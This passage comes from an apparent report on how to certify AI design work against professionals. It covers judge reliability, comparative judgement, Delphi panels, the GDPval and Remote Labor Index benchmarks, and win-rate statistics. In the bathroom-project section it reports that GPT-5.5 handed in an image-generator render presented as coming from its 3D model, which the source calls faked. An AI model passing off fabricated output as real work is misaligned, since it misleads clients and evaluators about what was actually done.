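The figures for poems are derived from a 2008 study by Kaufman, Baer and colleagues, which Cseh and Jeffries summarise. Ten poets and 106 college students rated more than 200 poems. The poets' ratings had a reliability of 0.83, compared with 0.53 for a panel of ten students. All 106 students together reached 0.94 because there were so many of them. Applying the formula in reverse to the panels of ten gives a reliability of about 0.33 for one poet and 0.10 for one student.

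Cseh and Jeffries warn that adding judges can inflate consensus in this way, and compare the result to a false positive. The comparison is a little unfair, because the average of 106 students is stable, and another 106 similar students would give nearly the same one. The mistake is to treat that stability as a sign that individual students agree, or that they know anything about poetry. A developer could support a parity claim with a high reliability figure just by hiring many judges, so a certifier should publish one judge's reliability next to the panel's.

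The formula assumes that the judges are equally reliable, judge the same quality, and make independent errors. It also assumes that the works in the test will vary in quality as much as the works used to estimate $r$. If the variance in quality were half as large, $r$ would fall from 0.24 to about 0.14, and the panel would need 15 judges instead of eight to reach 0.7. The 0.24 comes from a single pair of experts, and another pair might have agreed more or less.

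### Comparing works in pairs

In 1927 the psychologist Louis Thurstone proposed a way to build a measurement scale from comparisons, at first for sensations such as loudness. Kimbell (2021) recounts how the method reached school design projects in *Examining the reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgement (ACJ) as an assessment tool*. It attracted examiners because a judge's severity, which affects the marks they give, doesn't affect which of two projects they judge to be better.

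Most researchers now analyse the comparisons with the Bradley-Terry model, which Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. The model assigns each work $i$ a positive strength $\pi_i$. As Hamilton and Tawn (2024), in *Parameter estimation methods in Comparative Judgement*, set it out, the probability that judges prefer work $i$ to work $j$ is

$$p_{ij} = \frac{\pi_i}{\pi_i + \pi_j}, \qquad \text{or equivalently} \qquad \ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1 - p_{ij}} = \lambda_i - \lambda_j, \quad \text{where } \lambda_i = \ln \pi_i.$$

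The second form is a Rasch model in which a rival work takes the place of the juror's severity and the criterion's difficulty.

Suppose jurors compare the terraced library with the bridge 30 times and prefer the terraces 20 times, and they also prefer the bridge to the buried scheme 20 times out of 30. Each winner is twice as strong as its rival, so the three strengths are in the ratio 4 : 2 : 1. The model predicts that the terraces will beat the buried scheme with probability 4/5, or 24 times in 30, although nobody has compared the two. If the jurors then compare them and split 15 to 15, a single scale doesn't describe their judgements well, and the certifier should find out why before publishing a ranking.

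The largest early trial in design education was e-scape, which Kimbell helped to run in England and Wales. Pupils at 17 schools spent seven hours on the same design task and produced 357 digital portfolios of drawings, photographs, video and notes. Twenty-eight judges, most of them teachers from those schools, made 3,416 comparisons between pairs of portfolios, about 5% of the possible pairs, so each portfolio was compared about 19 times. The reported reliability was 0.95, far higher than the architecture schools achieved with marks.

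That figure is a scale separation reliability, or SSR, which is the share of the variance in the estimated strengths that remains after the analyst subtracts the estimation error. On the logarithmic scale the e-scape portfolios had a standard deviation of almost 3, and a typical portfolio's standard error was 0.67, so

$$\text{SSR} = \frac{2.98^2 - 0.67^2}{2.98^2} \approx 0.95.$$

### Why adaptive pairing can inflate reliability

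The trial's adaptive software used earlier results to choose the next pair of portfolios. For the first four rounds it matched portfolios with equal numbers of wins, as a Swiss chess tournament does. After that it looked for pairs in which the stronger portfolio had odds of about two to one of winning. Close pairs make better use of judges' time, because judges learn little by comparing an excellent portfolio with a dreadful one.

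An adaptive tool can choose later pairs that are unlikely to expose its early mistakes. Suppose four libraries are equally good and jurors decide by tossing a coin. In the first round A beats B, and C beats D. The tool then matches the winners, A and C, and the losers, B and D. However those tosses fall, the results will form a consistent order, with one library on top, two in the middle and one at the bottom. If the organisers had fixed the same four pairs in advance, the tosses would have produced a contradictory circle, such as A over B, B over D, D over C and C over A, one time in eight. The adaptive tool removed the chance of a contradiction, and an analyst who ignores how the pairs were chosen will mistake this consistency for agreement among the jurors. With more works and more rounds, lucky works are mostly compared with other lucky works, so the estimated strengths spread too far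 apart and the SSR rises.

This inflation can be very large. *The reliability of Adaptive Comparative Judgment* (Bramley and Wheadon, 2015) reports simulations in which random data produced reliabilities above 0.8. Kimbell also reports a study in which two separate teams of judges ranked the same real essays with the e-scape software. The SSR was 0.95, but the two rankings correlated at only 0.64. Two similar studies of mathematics produced correlations of 0.86 and 0.87 with an SSR of about 0.9, so the inflation is not inevitable.

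The software's developers accepted the criticism and proposed leaving a wider gap between paired works, so that the stronger would win about 82% of the time, and running at least 15 rounds before trusting the SSR. Kimbell reports that Bramley, who had raised the problem, thought this would remove the inflation. Hamilton and Tawn address the inflation statistically instead. In their simulations of 100 works over 20 rounds, the most common correction to the estimated strengths worked well for random pairs but failed for Swiss-style pairs, while a less common one worked for both. A certifier could more simply pair works at random and pay for more comparisons.

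Studies disagree about how many comparisons each work needs. Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025), in *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, analysed 101 sets of comparisons and found that ten per work generally suffice, though they recommend an SSR of 0.8 rather than the customary 0.7. *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* (2022) recommends 41 per work, based on simulations of when the estimated spread of quality becomes accurate, which is a stricter test. For 40 library schemes, the first rule requires 200 comparisons and the second 820. At the Delft teachers' pace of one minute per comparison, judging would take a little over three hours under the first rule and nearly fourteen under the second.

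The Delft comparisons came from an adaptive tool too, so the reliability of 0.61 that van den Heuvel and Bohm report may be too high. Some of their teachers also complained that they could not declare a tie, which made parts of the ranking feel arbitrary to them. A certifier also cannot tell from the comparisons why judges preferred the bridge scheme, unless the organisers ask them for reasons. Buckley and Kimbell note in *Adaptive Comparative Judgement* that research on the adaptive method has left the thinking behind judges' choices largely implicit.

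### Delphi panels and deliberating juries

Both methods described so far keep the judges apart, but architectural competitions seldom do so to the end. Jeffries observes that competition judges may begin independently but usually confer and compromise in the final stages, and suggests that highly creative work may need more debate than Amabile's technique allows. A good argument for conferring is that jurors can point out problems the others have missed. If one juror notices that the buried library has no second escape route, the others would not learn this from an average of private marks.

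When panel members talk, rank and eloquence also influence their judgements, which may explain some of the agreement in the Turkish architecture juries. The Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s to pool experts' forecasts, is meant to let panel members exchange information without social pressure. Members answer a question privately. An organiser sends everyone an anonymous summary of the answers, usually with the reasons behind them, and the members answer again. After two or more rounds, the organiser reports the final answers. Because the summaries are anonymous, members can't tell whether an objection came from someone junior or whether a senior member has changed their mind.

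Opinions usually converge over the rounds, but they can converge on a wrong answer. Cost estimates can illustrate this because they can later be checked against builders' bids. Suppose five experts estimate the cost of the buried library, in millions of euros, at 3.2, 3.3, 3.4, 3.5 and 4.6. The fifth has seen that the hillside needs a large retaining wall, and the lowest bid will be 4.5. The organiser circulates only the median, 3.4, and the second-round estimates are 3.3, 3.4, 3.4, 3.5 and 3.8. The range has shrunk from 1.4 to 0.5, but the average has moved from 3.60 to 3.48, further from the lowest bid. The fifth expert gave way because the others outnumbered them. If the organiser had also circulated the fifth expert's reason, the other four might have raised their estimates instead.

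A mistake about a building's cost will be found when the bids come in, but a jury that converges on the wrong view of its character may never learn of the error. Convergence also invalidates the Spearman-Brown calculation, because jurors who have seen one another's marks no longer make independent errors, and five of them may be little more reliable than one. A certifier can get the benefit of discussion without losing the jurors' independent judgements by collecting independent marks before the discussion, collecting private marks again afterwards, and publishing both sets with the reasons for any large change. A second, separate jury would be a further check, as it would for design review, though two juries could share a prejudice.

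### What averaging cannot repair

Suppose ten jurors each mark the buried library out of 10. Five admire buildings that disappear into the landscape and give it 9. The other five think a public building should be visible from the street and give it 3. The mean is 6, a mark that no juror gave or would defend. All ten jurors find the bridge scheme decent but a bit dull and give it 6, so its mean is also 6. A certifier who reports only the means will call the two schemes equal and leave out that the library delighted half the panel and dismayed the other half.

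Adding jurors makes this worse in one respect, because a hundred jurors from the same two schools of taste would fix the mean at 6 more precisely, and a precise number looks more trustworthy. The result also depends on who chose the panel. The buried library scores 7.2 with seven admirers and three critics, and 4.8 with three admirers and seven critics. Pairwise comparison has the same weakness, since an even split between two camps gives the same estimated strengths as a panel that can't tell the two works apart. High reliability doesn't rule out a split either, because the camps may agree about most of the works and disagree about one or two. For pairwise comparisons, *On the Bias and Stability of the Results of Comparative Judgment* lists raters with different underlying standards among the conditions in which the SSR may be too high.

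Averaging reduces a bias that all the jurors share, such as the preference for glowing windows, even less. Suppose the libraries' real quality contributes a variance of 1 to the jurors' marks, the glow of the windows contributes 1, and individual noise contributes 2, and that the glow is unrelated to quality. The intraclass correlation counts the effect of the windows as a difference between the works, because every juror responds to the glow in the same way.

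| Jurors | Reliability of the average | Share of its variance that reflects quality |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 4 | 0.80 | 0.40 |
| 16 | 0.94 | 0.47 |
| 100 | 0.99 | 0.50 |

Averaging removes the noise, so both columns rise at first. But half of what remains is a shared preference for glowing windows, which no number of jurors will remove. An AI that had learned to draw such windows could therefore match experts in the judgement of a 100-person panel, even though the panel's reliability is almost perfect. The panel has to correct for this preference in some other way, such as by judging plain drawings instead of renderings or by including people who do not share the profession's habits.

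### One verdict or a distribution

The certifier must decide whether to publish one result for the whole panel or the spread of the jurors' opinions. A single result is easier to act on, since the town will build only one library and a panel appointed by contract to settle a question has to give an answer. The average is also steadier than the individual marks, which reflect jurors' lapses as well as their convictions. A list of ten opinions is easy to abuse, because a developer can advertise only the three jurors who loved the AI's work and a rival can quote only the three who hated it.

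Reporting the distribution of scores shows the client how much the experts disagree, which may be what the client most needs to know. Edwards and colleagues compare their AI judges with each expert separately, partly because their experts differed by about one point in six on average and a mean would often be a score that neither had given. If half the jurors gave the buried library a 9 and half gave it a 3, a town that saw only the mean of 6 would not know to ask which half its residents resemble.

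A small panel gives only a rough estimate of how expert opinion is distributed, though. If seven jurors out of ten prefer the AI's library, the share of similar experts who would do so could plausibly be anywhere from 35% to 93%. One divided vote also can't show whether the panel contains two schools of taste or ten people with noisy judgement. To find out, the certifier needs to check whether the same jurors agree with each other across many works. The e-scape software helped with part of this by calculating a misfit figure for each portfolio, which flagged the ones that had divided the judges.

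A sensible certifier would set the rule for reaching an overall verdict before anyone sees the works, then publish each juror's independent marks with the verdict, anonymously if necessary. If the jurors keep splitting into the same two groups, the certifier can report a verdict for each group, describe what each values, and let the town decide which group's verdict to follow for its library.

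## Blind comparisons of AI work with professional work

In a blind comparison, the judges don't know who made which work. This keeps a shared distrust of machines, or a shared admiration for them, from biasing the results, which averaging the judges' scores can't do. GDPval, OpenAI's test of professional tasks, uses blind comparisons but covers little design. The Center for AI Safety and Scale AI built the Remote Labor Index from freelance projects, including a good deal of design, but its comparisons aren't blind. GPT-5.2's work was judged at least as good as a professional's 70.9% of the time on GDPval and 2.5% of the time on the Remote Labor Index. A certifier who relies on either test needs to know why the results differ so much.

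### How GDPval gets from a brief to a verdict

Patwardhan and colleagues started with the nine sectors that each contribute more than 5% of US GDP, and chose the mainly digital occupations with the largest total wages in each. The resulting 44 occupations don't include architects or designers. The closest to design are mechanical engineers, industrial engineers, and film and video editors.

Experienced people in each occupation then wrote tasks based on their own work. Each task has a request, often with reference files, and a finished deliverable to compare with the AI's. One industrial engineer described redesign tasks that had detailed drawings and precise measurements and required attention to visibility and walking distances. Planning the inside of a library is similar work. The full set has 1,320 tasks, but the published scores come from 220 of them, five for each occupation. Those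 220 tasks take a professional about seven hours each on average.

A model attempts each of the 220 tasks three times, and three professionals from the relevant occupation compare each attempt with the human deliverable. According to the research group Epoch AI, a grader sees only the task and two unlabelled deliverables. The grader then picks the better one or calls a tie, and gives reasons in writing. That makes nine comparisons per task and 1,980 per model. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average, so grading one model takes roughly as many hours as one person works in a year.

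To measure how far the graders agree, Patwardhan and colleagues score a win for the AI as 1, a tie as 0.5 and a loss as 0. If two graders give the same deliverable scores of $H_1$ and $H_2$, their agreement is

$$1 - |H_1 - H_2|.$$

When one grader prefers the AI's work, their agreement with a second grader is scored as 100% if the second also prefers it, 50% if the second calls a tie, and 0% if the second prefers the professional's work. The experts' 71% agreement is the average of these scores (70.8% before rounding). If graders call wins, ties and losses equally often, ties raise the agreement expected by chance from 50% to about 56%.

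Agreement was highest for the weakest models, whose work was easiest to tell from a professional's. It therefore tends to fall as an AI approaches parity. The teachers at Delft had the same difficulty with applicants of similar quality. Patwardhan and colleagues also took deliverables by GPT-5 that had lost to the professional's and showed them to other experts in the same occupation. In about 23% of their ratings, the new experts thought GPT-5's work was better.

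### The scores since September 2025

Claude Opus 4.1 scored highest in the first round, with 47.6% wins or ties. The first version of the paper described this as "just over half the tasks", which Patwardhan and colleagues later corrected to "just under half". Fortune (2025) reported that GPT-5.2 had reached 70.9% by December. At the ICLR machine-learning conference in 2026, Patwardhan and colleagues reported a top result of roughly 74% against industry experts.

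That result came from GPT-5.2 Pro, according to *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?*, a review for Epoch AI by Brand and Burnham (2026). GPT-5.2 Pro won 60% of comparisons and tied 14%, while GPT-5.2 at its highest reasoning setting won 50% and tied 21%. The gap between the two models is ten percentage points if only wins count, and three if ties also count in the AI's favour.

OpenAI's *Introducing GPT‑5.5* (2026), published in April, listed higher win-or-tie rates of 84.9% for GPT-5.5 and 80.3% for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, without specifying whether people had graded the work. The launch table in OpenAI's *GPT‑5.6* (2026), from July, has no win-or-tie rate. It instead gives scores from GDPval-AA, a version run by the testing firm Artificial Analysis. As Brand and Burnham described it in February, GDPval-AA uses an AI judge to compare models' work and includes no human deliverables.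 Its scores can therefore rank models but cannot show that a model matches professionals. The 74% for GPT-5.2 Pro remains the highest of these scores that is clearly based on experts' verdicts. Brand and Burnham note that OpenAI does not state how many judges it uses for newer models.

None of these figures is specific to design. Patwardhan and colleagues found that the strongest models came close to parity with professionals in government, retail and wholesale trade, and that every model did poorly in some occupations. A separate rate for mechanical engineers would be based on five briefs, however many graders judged them. The first-round results closest to design concern presentation. Claude Opus 4.1 did best on every file type except plain text and excelled at document formatting and slide layout, while GPT-5 was better at following instructions.

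### What the blinding did not hide

A comparison isn't blind if graders can tell from the work who made it, even when the names are removed. OpenAI removed the models' names from the file names but didn't change the style or content of the work. OpenAI's models often used em dashes, Claude often wrote in the first person, and Grok occasionally referred to itself as Grok. OpenAI had also told the graders the purpose of the project, so they had reason to look for AI work. Patwardhan and colleagues acknowledge that the expert graders may have guessed the source of some deliverables.

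Jurors who recognise the AI's work can shift the result in either direction. Suppose an AI and an architect design equally good libraries, so that a jury unable to tell whose design was whose would choose the AI's in 50 of 100 pairs. Suppose also that the jurors recognise the AI's drawings in 60 pairs, about 30 of which the AI would otherwise have won. If distrust makes them switch to the architect in 6 of those 30, the AI wins 44 pairs. If they are instead impressed that a machine can draw so well, and switch to the AI in 6 pairs, it wins 56.

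A certifier can check the blinding by asking people to guess which work is the AI's. Someone who thinks AI is bad at design will pick the worse design, and will often be right without recognising the AI's work, so correct guesses alone don't show that the blinding failed. The most informative pairs are those where the jury split evenly on which design was better, because if people can still identify the AI's work there, something other than its quality reveals its source.

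Drawings and models can reveal that an AI made them in more ways than a memo can. For example, the lettering may be nonsensical, or a house may change between views. Organisers could remove some of these clues by requiring plain line drawings at a fixed scale. This would work better for the design of a library than for a poster, because in graphic design the jury is supposed to judge the presentation.

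### Clear briefs and tidy pages

Blinding also doesn't make GDPval's one-shot tasks more like real commissions. The graders rated 89% of the requests as well specified. Patwardhan and colleagues tested how much the detail matters by writing shorter versions, on average 42% of the original length, that left out details such as where to find data, how to approach the problem and how to format the result. GPT-5 did worse on these, mainly because it struggled to work out the context. A town's request for a library is more like the shorter versions, since the town may not know what it wants from the children's area until an architect asks.

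Layout also influences the graders. More than half of GPT-5's PDFs contained stray black squares, and 86% of its PowerPoint files had egregious formatting errors. The researchers then prompted the same model to turn every page into an image and inspect it, check its work for correctness, and avoid wordiness. The black squares disappeared, the share of PowerPoint files with egregious errors fell to 64%, and graders preferred GPT-5's work 5 percentage points more often, though some of that gain may have come from better content.

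Whether it is a flaw in the test that graders reward appearance depends on the occupation. An accountant's client might not care much about fonts. Layout is a graphic designer's work, so graders who reward it are judging the right thing. Architecture is a harder case because attractive drawings are part of the service but can also distract a jury from a plan that doesn't work.

### Freelance projects and the reasonable client

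*Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) contains 240 projects that professionals had already finished, most of them collected through the freelance platform Upwork. They cover 23 categories, including architecture, product design, graphic design, animation, and 3D modelling and computer-aided design (CAD). Each project includes a brief, any files the work requires, and the professional's deliverable. The average project took 28.9 hours and cost $633, though half took 11.5 hours or less.

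Three evaluators judge each AI deliverable. They read the brief and study the professional's work before the AI's, so they know which is which. Each evaluator then chooses one of three ratings: the AI's work falls short and a reasonable client would not accept it; it satisfies the brief as well as the professional's work and a client would accept it; or it meets that standard and is better overall. The index's main score, the automation rate, is the share of projects on which a majority finds the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

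Mazeika and colleagues tried detailed rubrics before settling on this overall judgement. They found that an AI's work could satisfy a rubric and still fail professional standards, particularly in design, which supports the view that rubrics can leave out what matters most.

The evaluators in this test, who are trained workers and subject experts, imagine a reasonable client and judge the work as they think that client would. This is meant to keep their personal preferences out of the verdict. It is a sensible way to test whether an AI could do paid work, but it doesn't quite test whether the AI matches experts, because clients and experts can want different things, as the Canadian architects and laypeople did.

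Evaluators who know which work is the professional's could be biased against the AI. When the brief is open-ended, an evaluator who has just studied the professional's terraced library might fault the AI's bridge for lacking terraces, even if it meets the brief just as well. The evaluators' training also covered common AI failures, though it included an instruction not to penalise the AI for minor flaws if the professional's work had similar ones.

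### What the index found

In October 2025 the best agent was Manus, with an automation rate of 2.5%, or six projects out of 240. The evaluators agreed with one another 94.4% of the time, which is less impressive than it looks. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree on

$$0.975^2 + 0.025^2 \approx 95.1\%$$

of them. Individual evaluators may have passed more projects than the majority did. If each passed 5%, chance agreement would be 90.5%, and Cohen's kappa would be about 0.41. In either case, the percentage is high mainly because almost everything failed, and it says little about whether evaluators can recognise an acceptable design when they see one.

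The evaluators also compared pairs of AI deliverables, choosing one or calling a tie. They agreed 56.9% of the time, compared with 33% by chance, a kappa of about 0.36. That is closer to the agreement designers reach elsewhere. Mazeika and colleagues expect agreement on the main verdict to fall as AI work becomes more complex, and suggest using more experienced evaluators and longer evaluations to counter this.

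They also re-examined every AI deliverable that an evaluator had passed, but checked only a random 50 of the comparisons for work that evaluators had wrongly failed. They found no such errors among the 50, which implies with 95% confidence that the true rate is at most 5.8%. This firmly supports the conclusion that the agents failed most projects. It supports the exact success rate less well, because 5.8% of Manus's 234 failures is about 14 projects, more than twice its six successes.

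By mid-2026 the best rate had risen sixfold. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 6.3% for GPT-5.5, 8.3% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, which is 38 projects out of 240. The index averages about ten projects per category, which is still too few to judge AI performance on architecture separately.

The agents also worked under better conditions than in the first round, when one of the set-ups stopped after an hour by default. In 2026 they had up to 24 hours per project and a desktop with more than 30 professional applications. A second AI agent criticised each deliverable as a demanding client would, and the first revised it until the critic accepted it or the budget ran out. The budget was $50 for most models and $150 for Fable 5, which costs more to use. A certificate based on the 15.8% would have to cover this whole arrangement,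 because the result doesn't show how Fable 5 would do with an hour and no critic.

### A bathroom render without a bathroom

One of the architecture projects shows how much a judgment can depend on which files the judge opens. The client supplied a scan of the official property plan, photographs of the site, and measurements. They asked for a clean floor plan with dimensions, several furniture layouts, and photorealistic renders of a redesigned bathroom.

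A designer would normally build a 3D model to the measured dimensions, add materials and lighting, and have software calculate the picture. The picture then has the same geometry as the model. If the basin is too close to the door in the model, it will be too close in the picture, and the client can object before plumbing work starts.

GPT-5.5 delivered a 3D model and a render. The 3D model was a malformed set of volumes with no surface materials. The render looks like a decent bathroom, but it came from an image generator, not the 3D model, and the Center for AI Safety calls it faked. An image generator can draw a convincing bathroom without using the client's measurements, so this one may not fit in the room.

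A judge who saw only the render could reasonably have thought it professional. One who compared it with the floor plan might have noticed a window on the wrong wall, if the render showed a window. Opening the 3D model reveals the error immediately. Chen and colleagues' AI judge was given only a single image of each work, so it could not have found the error.

Hiding who made the work would not have exposed the render either, and might have made it harder to catch. An evaluator who knows that an AI did the work, and that AI agents sometimes substitute generated images for real output, has a good reason to open the model. A blind trial can restore this scrutiny by requiring every juror to check every file, whoever made it. For the town's library, jurors would confirm that the views, plans and model all show the same building before judging its character.

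The newer models did better on this project. Fable 5 produced the strongest floor plan and 3D model of the three, but the Center for AI Safety did not consider its work good enough for a client to accept as finished.

### Why the two tests differ so much

| | GDPval | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|
| Typical output | Text, documents, spreadsheets, slides | 3D models, drawings, graphics, video, audio |
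| Average time for a professional | About 7 hours | 28.9 hours |
| Judges | Professionals in the same occupation | Trained workers and subject experts |
| Do the judges know which work is the AI's? | Not officially, but they may guess | Yes |
| Question | Which is better, or are they equal? | Is the AI's work as good, and would a client accept it? |
| Average time per judgement | More than an hour | 11.4 minutes |
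| GPT-5.2 | 70.9% | 2.5% |
| GPT-5.5 | 84.9% (graders not specified) | 6.3% |

Both scores count the AI's wins and ties against a professional, although GDPval's graders state a preference and the index's evaluators decide whether to accept the work. That difference does not easily explain the gap between the scores, because acceptance is not always the harder test. When other experts reviewed the GPT-5 work that had lost in GDPval, they most often judged it acceptable but weaker than the professional's, and they rated only about 29% of it as bad or catastrophic. GPT-5 would have scored higher if OpenAI had asked whether the work was usable.

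Many of the AI deliverables that failed in the index would also have lost a blind comparison with the professional's work, whatever question the graders were asked. In the first round, about 36% of the AI deliverables were incomplete and about 18% had corrupted files. Some agents delivered eight seconds of video when the client had ordered eight minutes.

The kind of work explains more of the difference. Brand and Burnham point out that GDPval is mostly research and writing, while the index is mostly multimedia projects, which models are generally weaker at. The selection of projects widened the difference. Mazeika and colleagues left out content writing because AI could already do much of it, whereas OpenAI chose occupations by their wages. Even within the index, the agents' early successes were mostly in audio, report writing, logos and advertisements, and simple interactive charts.

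Project length is a less convincing explanation. In GDPval, models did best on tasks under two hours and steadily worse on longer ones. But in the index, the Center for AI Safety found that success, if anything, rose slightly as projects got longer. Models still fail at some work that takes a skilled person little time, such as transcribing music, yet in a few minutes they finish some illustrations that would take a person hours. A ten-hour floor plan may therefore be harder for an AI than a thirty-hour set of illustrations.

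Missing software accounts for some of the gap. The index's agents worked on Linux, which doesn't run Photoshop or the CAD program Fusion 360, so they used less capable substitutes. Brand and Burnham suspected that the first results understated what the models could do, partly for this reason and partly because of the one-hour limit. But Claude Opus 4.5 had more software and far more time and still scored only 4%, so the missing programs can't have been the main obstacle.

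GDPval's graders spent several times as long on each judgement as the index's evaluators, so haste does not explain the higher marks they gave the AI. The index's evaluators could stop at the first fatal flaw, and in 2025 they usually found one quickly. But time is only a rough guide to how thoroughly work was examined. A grader can read a report and check its sums in an hour, but looking at renders for that long will not show what is in a 3D model that nobody has opened. Brand and Burnham observe that little is known about how either test gets judges to think like a paying customer instead of reacting to superficial features.

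They also warn against reading too much into a high score on either test, because the tasks are self-contained and allow no conversation with the client. They expect high scores to mean that professionals will hand more of the execution to AI and spend more time planning and checking, not that AI can replace them from start to finish.

A direct comparison could show how much of the gap comes from the kind of work and how much from how it is judged. Practising architects would compare unlabelled deliverables from Fable 5 and the professionals for the index's architecture projects, spending an hour on each pair as GDPval's graders do. Separate evaluators would judge the same deliverables by the index's method. If Fable 5 did about equally badly both ways, the gap would come mainly from the kind of work. If the architects preferred its designs half the time while the evaluators rejected most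 of them, a certifier would have to decide which result the town should rely on.

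## What a win rate or an equivalence test shows about parity

A win rate near 50% can mean that the AI matches the professionals or that the jurors can't tell good work from bad. The rate also depends on how the analyst counts ties, and in a small trial, chance can move it by many percentage points. To claim parity from a win rate, a certifier has to account for these problems and then decide how large a gap between the AI and the professionals would matter.

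### How judging errors hide a difference

Suppose that one design in each pair really is better, that the AI's is the better one in a share $p$ of pairs, and that a juror picks the wrong design with probability $e$, whoever made it. The AI can win because its design is better and the juror sees this, or because its design is worse and the juror makes a mistake. Its observed win rate is therefore

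$$w = p(1-e) + (1-p)e = p(1-2e) + e.$$

If the AI's library is better on 20% of briefs ($p = 0.20$) and jurors err a quarter of the time ($e = 0.25$), the AI wins $p(1-2e) + e$ of comparisons, which is 0.20 × 0.5 + 0.25, or 35%. If jurors err half the time, as they would if they tossed coins, $1-2e$ is zero and the AI wins 50% of comparisons whatever $p$ is.

Jurors' errors also make a superior AI look closer to parity. An AI with the better design on 80% of briefs wins only 65% of comparisons when jurors pick the worse design a quarter of the time. That AI still comes out ahead of the professionals, but the same errors bring an inferior AI closer to being wrongly certified as their equal.

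Jurors may also err more often in one direction. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, derive a general formula for AI judges that mark answers right or wrong. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, notes that the formula also holds for win rates. In one of Lee and colleagues' examples, the judge accepts 30% of wrong answers and rejects 10% of correct ones. A jury with those error rates would choose the AI's library in 30% of the pairs where the professional's is better, and the professional's in 10% of the pairs where the AI's is better. An AI whose library is better in only a third of pairs would then win half of them.

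Hiring more jurors doesn't remove the bias if the analyst averages their verdicts, because every verdict has the same bias. Taking the majority of three jurors on each pair reduces it if their mistakes are independent. If each juror is wrong 25% of the time, the majority is wrong about 16% of the time, and the AI that deserves a 20% win rate gets 29% instead of 35%.

### What the experts' agreement says about their errors

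A certifier seldom knows $e$, but can estimate it from how often jurors agree. Two jurors agree when both are right or both are wrong, so with independent errors they agree with probability $(1-e)^2 + e^2$. Experts in GDPval agreed 70.8% of the time, which gives an $e$ of about 0.18. The professional designers who compared phone screens for Peng and colleagues agreed on 62.4% of pairs, which gives about 0.25. The certifier could then work backwards from the observed win rate:

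$$p = \frac{w - e}{1 - 2e}.$$

With an $e$ of 0.18, an observed 40% becomes about 34%, and an observed 60% becomes about 66%.

These corrected figures are rough. The formula allows only two outcomes, but GDPval's graders could also call ties, which earned half credit in the agreement score. The formula also assumes the same error rate for every pair. If experts were instead always right on 42% of tasks and guessed on the rest, they would still agree 70.8% of the time, but their average error rate would be 0.29. Mistakes that all the jurors share don't lower agreement, so $e$ can be higher than agreement suggests.

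Dividing the estimate by $1-2e$ to correct it also widens its margin of error. The margin doubles at an error rate of 25% and grows fivefold at 40%. Fiedler found a worse problem when comparing two AI models on biology questions. Correcting both models' scores with a judge's error rates measured on only one of them led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was ahead. A jury's error rate on pairs of professional designs might also differ when one of the designs is an AI's.

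A juror's verdict can be an error only if there is a right answer. Lee and colleagues assume that people agree on the correct verdict, or that a fixed procedure has settled their disagreements, but the phone-screen designers mostly cited differences of taste. If 35% of qualified architects would prefer the AI's library on reflection, "correcting" that figure to 20% would treat some of their real preferences as mistakes. A win rate of 50% would then mean that experts prefer the AI's work as often as they prefer professionals' work, which is a reasonable meaning of parity. Repeating some pairs would help a certifier distinguish error from taste, since a juror who keeps changing sides is probably not expressing a settled taste.

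### Where parity lies when judges can call a tie

Many trials report the win-or-tie rate, the share of comparisons in which the AI's work is better than or equal to the professional's. Parity on this measure isn't at 50%. If two equally good experts tie on a share $t$ of tasks, each wins half of the remaining tasks, so each has a win-or-tie rate of

$$t + \frac{1-t}{2} = \frac{1+t}{2}.$$

If a win rate counts ties as wins and 20% of tasks end in ties, an AI at parity with experts has a rate of 60%, so an AI with a rate of 55% is behind. Judges who choose win, tie and loss at random give any AI about 67%, and a judge who calls every pair a tie gives it a rate of 100%.

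The share of ties differs between models, so no single win-or-tie rate marks parity for a whole leaderboard. On OpenAI's official GDPval leaderboard, as quoted in the documentation for *Inspect Evals*, a public collection of AI tests, GPT-5 at its low reasoning setting won 31.9% of comparisons and won or tied 34.6%. Under 3% were therefore ties, and parity for that model is a win-or-tie rate of about 51%. With 14% ties for GPT-5.2 Pro and 21% for GPT-5.2, parity is 57% and 60.5%. Both models are above parity, but by less than a comparison with 50% would suggest. Claude Opus 4.1, at 47.6%, is below parity whatever its share of ties, because parity is never below 50%.

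An easier way to handle ties is to count each as half a win, which keeps parity at 50%. GPT-5.2 Pro then scores 67% and GPT-5.2 about 60%. A certifier should also publish wins, ties and losses separately, because a tie can occur when both designs satisfy the client or when both disappoint.

### How many briefs a trial needs

Even perfect judges see only a sample of the work an AI might do. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats the questions in a test as a random draw from a much larger set, and gives the standard error of a success rate $w$ over $n$ independent questions as $\sqrt{w(1-w)/n}$. Multiplying by 1.96 gives the distance from the estimate to either end of a 95% confidence interval. For 220 tasks and a rate near 50%,

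$$1.96 \times \sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{220}} \approx 0.066.$$

An observed 50% is therefore compatible with a true win rate from about 43% to 57%. GDPval has five tasks per occupation, for which the same formula gives a margin of 44 points either way, though it is only a rough guide with so few tasks. Halving an interval takes four times as many tasks.

Asking more experts to grade the same task is less informative than it seems. If a brief happens to suit the AI, all the jurors will tend to favour its design. The usual adjustment is the statistician Leslie Kish's design effect, which *GYROval* (2026), a test of AI models' cultural values, recommends for repeated measurements. With $k$ grades per task and a correlation of $\rho$ between grades of the same task, the equivalent number of independent grades is

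$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{nk}{1 + \rho(k-1)}.$$

If GDPval's 1,980 grades of 220 tasks were independent, the confidence interval would be 2.2 points either way. If the correlation $\rho$ between grades of the same task is 0.4, which is roughly what the experts' agreement would imply without ties, the 1,980 grades are equivalent to about 470 independent ones and the interval is 4.5 points either way. An unlimited number of grades on the same 220 tasks would narrow it only to about 4.2 points. Related briefs also widen the interval. In one reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that the correct standard error was three times the one calculated by treating the questions as independent. Ten briefs from one housing developer could be nearly as repetitive.

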